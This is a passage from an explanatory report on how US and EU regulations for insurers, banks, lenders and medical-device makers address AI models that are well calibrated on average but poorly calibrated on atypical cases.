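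An insurer could follow these rules while using a model that is well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on atypical patients, because the rules govern how people reach a decision, not how accurate the model is. The required review would catch many of the model's errors if reviewers were free to disagree with it, but far fewer if, as the plaintiffs allege, reviewers faced discipline for departing from the prediction.

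### State rules for insurers

Outside Medicare, US states regulate most insurance. Their regulators belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which in December 2023 adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin explains how regulators expect insurers to follow existing laws when they use AI, and it creates no new legal duties. It applies in a state only after that state's regulator issues it, and about half have done so.

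Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme covering AI systems that make or support its decisions, including decisions on claims. The programme should include validation and repeated testing, checks on the quality and suitability of the data, and monitoring for model drift, a decline in performance over time. Controls should be stricter where an error could do more harm to consumers or where people are less involved in the final decision. Insurers should also look for errors and unfair discrimination, and oversee models they buy from other companies.

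The invented insurer could meet these expectations with its fine-tuned model. The bulletin sets no minimum accuracy and requires no separate test on rare kinds of claims. The insurer could document a fall in errors from 1,125 to 580, a low ECE and regular monitoring of both. Because the bulletin expects controls to match the possible harm, a regulator would have some basis for asking about atypical claims, but would first have to suspect a problem.

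The older laws on claims handling depend less on statistics. The NAIC's model law on unfair claims practices, which many states have followed, makes it unfair to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation, or to deny one without promptly giving a reasonable and accurate explanation. An automatic rejection of the rainwater claim might break both rules if the language model missed the camera cable. However, the model law applies only to violations that are flagrant, or frequent enough to indicate a general business practice. Errors on rare claims are infrequent, so regulators might act only when a shared cause had produced hundreds of them.

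### Guidance on bank models

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that had been the main US guidance on testing bank models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It sets no enforceable standards. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

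The new guidance covers non-generative AI models but excludes generative AI, on the grounds that the technology is novel and changing rapidly. A language model that writes out a loan decision is therefore outside its scope. Typed decision models are harder to classify. They return only probabilities, as a traditional credit model does, but some, such as Li and Wagle's, read those probabilities from a generative model. The footnote containing the exclusion doesn't define "generative", so two banks could classify almost the same fine-tuned model differently. Banks should still choose suitable controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover.

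For models within its scope, the guidance describes several practices that could reveal poor calibration on atypical cases. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, and may test it on data from outside the training sample or from a later period. They compare predictions with real outcomes, possibly by back-testing or analysing outliers. They then monitor whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change, and consider recalibrating it if its performance goes beyond limits they have set. Once enough of the loans had ended, such monitoring should catch an error like the one Shoeibi and colleagues found after default rates rose at LendingClub.

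The Federal Reserve also considers it sound practice to assess the combined risk of several models, including risk from shared data, assumptions or methods. This is close to the calculation for the 400 unreviewed claims. Banks should try to understand the development data and performance of models from outside suppliers, although a supplier may keep some of this information secret.

A bank could follow all of this guidance and still use a model that performs badly on unusual applicants. Outlier analysis is one of several options, and the bank sets its own limits on performance. The guidance defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", and a bank can measure a model's importance by the size of the portfolio. Applicants who make up a twentieth of the portfolio may therefore receive little attention. If the bank wrongly refuses them, it loses only the profit on their loans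 and never finds out that it made a mistake. The guidance doesn't require tests by subgroup or human review of individual decisions.

In the same change, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance replaces earlier guidance on model risk, according to the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC and the other two regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, so more specific rules may follow.

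### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. These duties apply whatever kind of model the lender uses.

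A lender can give an accurate reason for a refusal that rests on a bad prediction. If its model leads it to refuse everyone who has been self-employed for less than a year, the lender can truthfully cite the length of their employment, even if most of these applicants would have repaid. A lender could therefore comply fully with the notice rules while using a model that is well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on unusual applicants.

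Giving accurate reasons may be harder for fine-tuned language models than meeting any accuracy standard. A model can write a plausible explanation that does not name the factors that determined its decision. A lender would have to test the explanation, for example by changing the stated factor and checking whether the decision changes. Requiring specific reasons still offers applicants some protection after the decision, because they can at least point out an unusual circumstance that the model did not account for.

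Regulation B also contains a statistical standard, but mainly for credit-scoring systems that use an applicant's age as a predictive factor. A lender must base such a system on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable preceding period, validate it with accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. The standard covers the system's general ability to predict who will repay and sets no separate requirement for rare kinds of applicant.

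### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest testing duties to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices or assess risk in life and health insurance, or help judges interpret facts and law. Car warranty claims are not on the list, so the invented insurer would probably not have these duties. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the start of the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover.

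Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics used. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or mention calibration. After fine-tuning, the invented insurer could declare an overall accuracy of 94.2%. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must also describe performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". A provider could comply by testing only groups defined by age and sex, without testing unusual cases within those groups.

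Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also look for biases and gaps in the data. Representative data don't solve the problem of rare cases, because a type of loan application that occurs once in 10,000 will appear only about twice in a representative set of 20,000. The duty to look for gaps is more useful, because a provider could meet it by collecting extra examples of such applications.

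Article 9, on risk management, provides the strongest legal argument against poor calibration on atypical cases. Providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. A provider could choose pooled ECE as its measure and pass the test, but after the research on atypical cases, it would be hard to argue that confident errors on them are unforeseeable. A provider that knew about the 33-point gap in the insurer's example and did nothing would probably breach Article 9 if the system were high-risk.

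Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, avoid relying on it too much, and override its output. The article doesn't require a person to check each decision, so a confidence threshold could be lawful, provided the overseers know how it fails. If the threshold keeps nearly all atypical cases from reaching them, a regulator could reasonably argue that their oversight isn't effective. No numerical test settles this, and the answer would probably depend on the harm an error could do.

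Article 72 also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most of the listed systems. A decision can be wrong even when its explanation is clear, as with refusals of credit in the United States.

### Medical devices

If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, the developer must provide evidence before sale that it is safe and effective for its intended use, or as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. For devices with AI, the FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers test on data that represent the intended patients, report results with confidence intervals, and analyse performance in subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, race or clinical characteristics. It also recommends that they explain how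 clinicians will use the output, describe the model's limitations, and plan how to monitor performance after sale.

Under guidance that the FDA completed in December 2024, a developer can ask the agency to approve a change control plan before fine-tuning a device that is already on sale. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests that each new version must pass, and the possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can retrain the model within its limits without making a new submission each time. But if the plan requires only that overall accuracy and calibration don't get worse, a new version could become more overconfident on rare diseases and still qualify. Setting a separate limit for those diseases could prevent this.

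The FDA's recommendations come closer than the other US rules discussed here to requiring a test on atypical cases, but they are not binding. Even a developer that follows them can analyse only the subgroups it has thought of and has enough patients to test. If it had only ten patients with a rare form of a disease, its estimate of the model's accuracy on them would be no more precise than the insurer's estimate from ten accessory claims.
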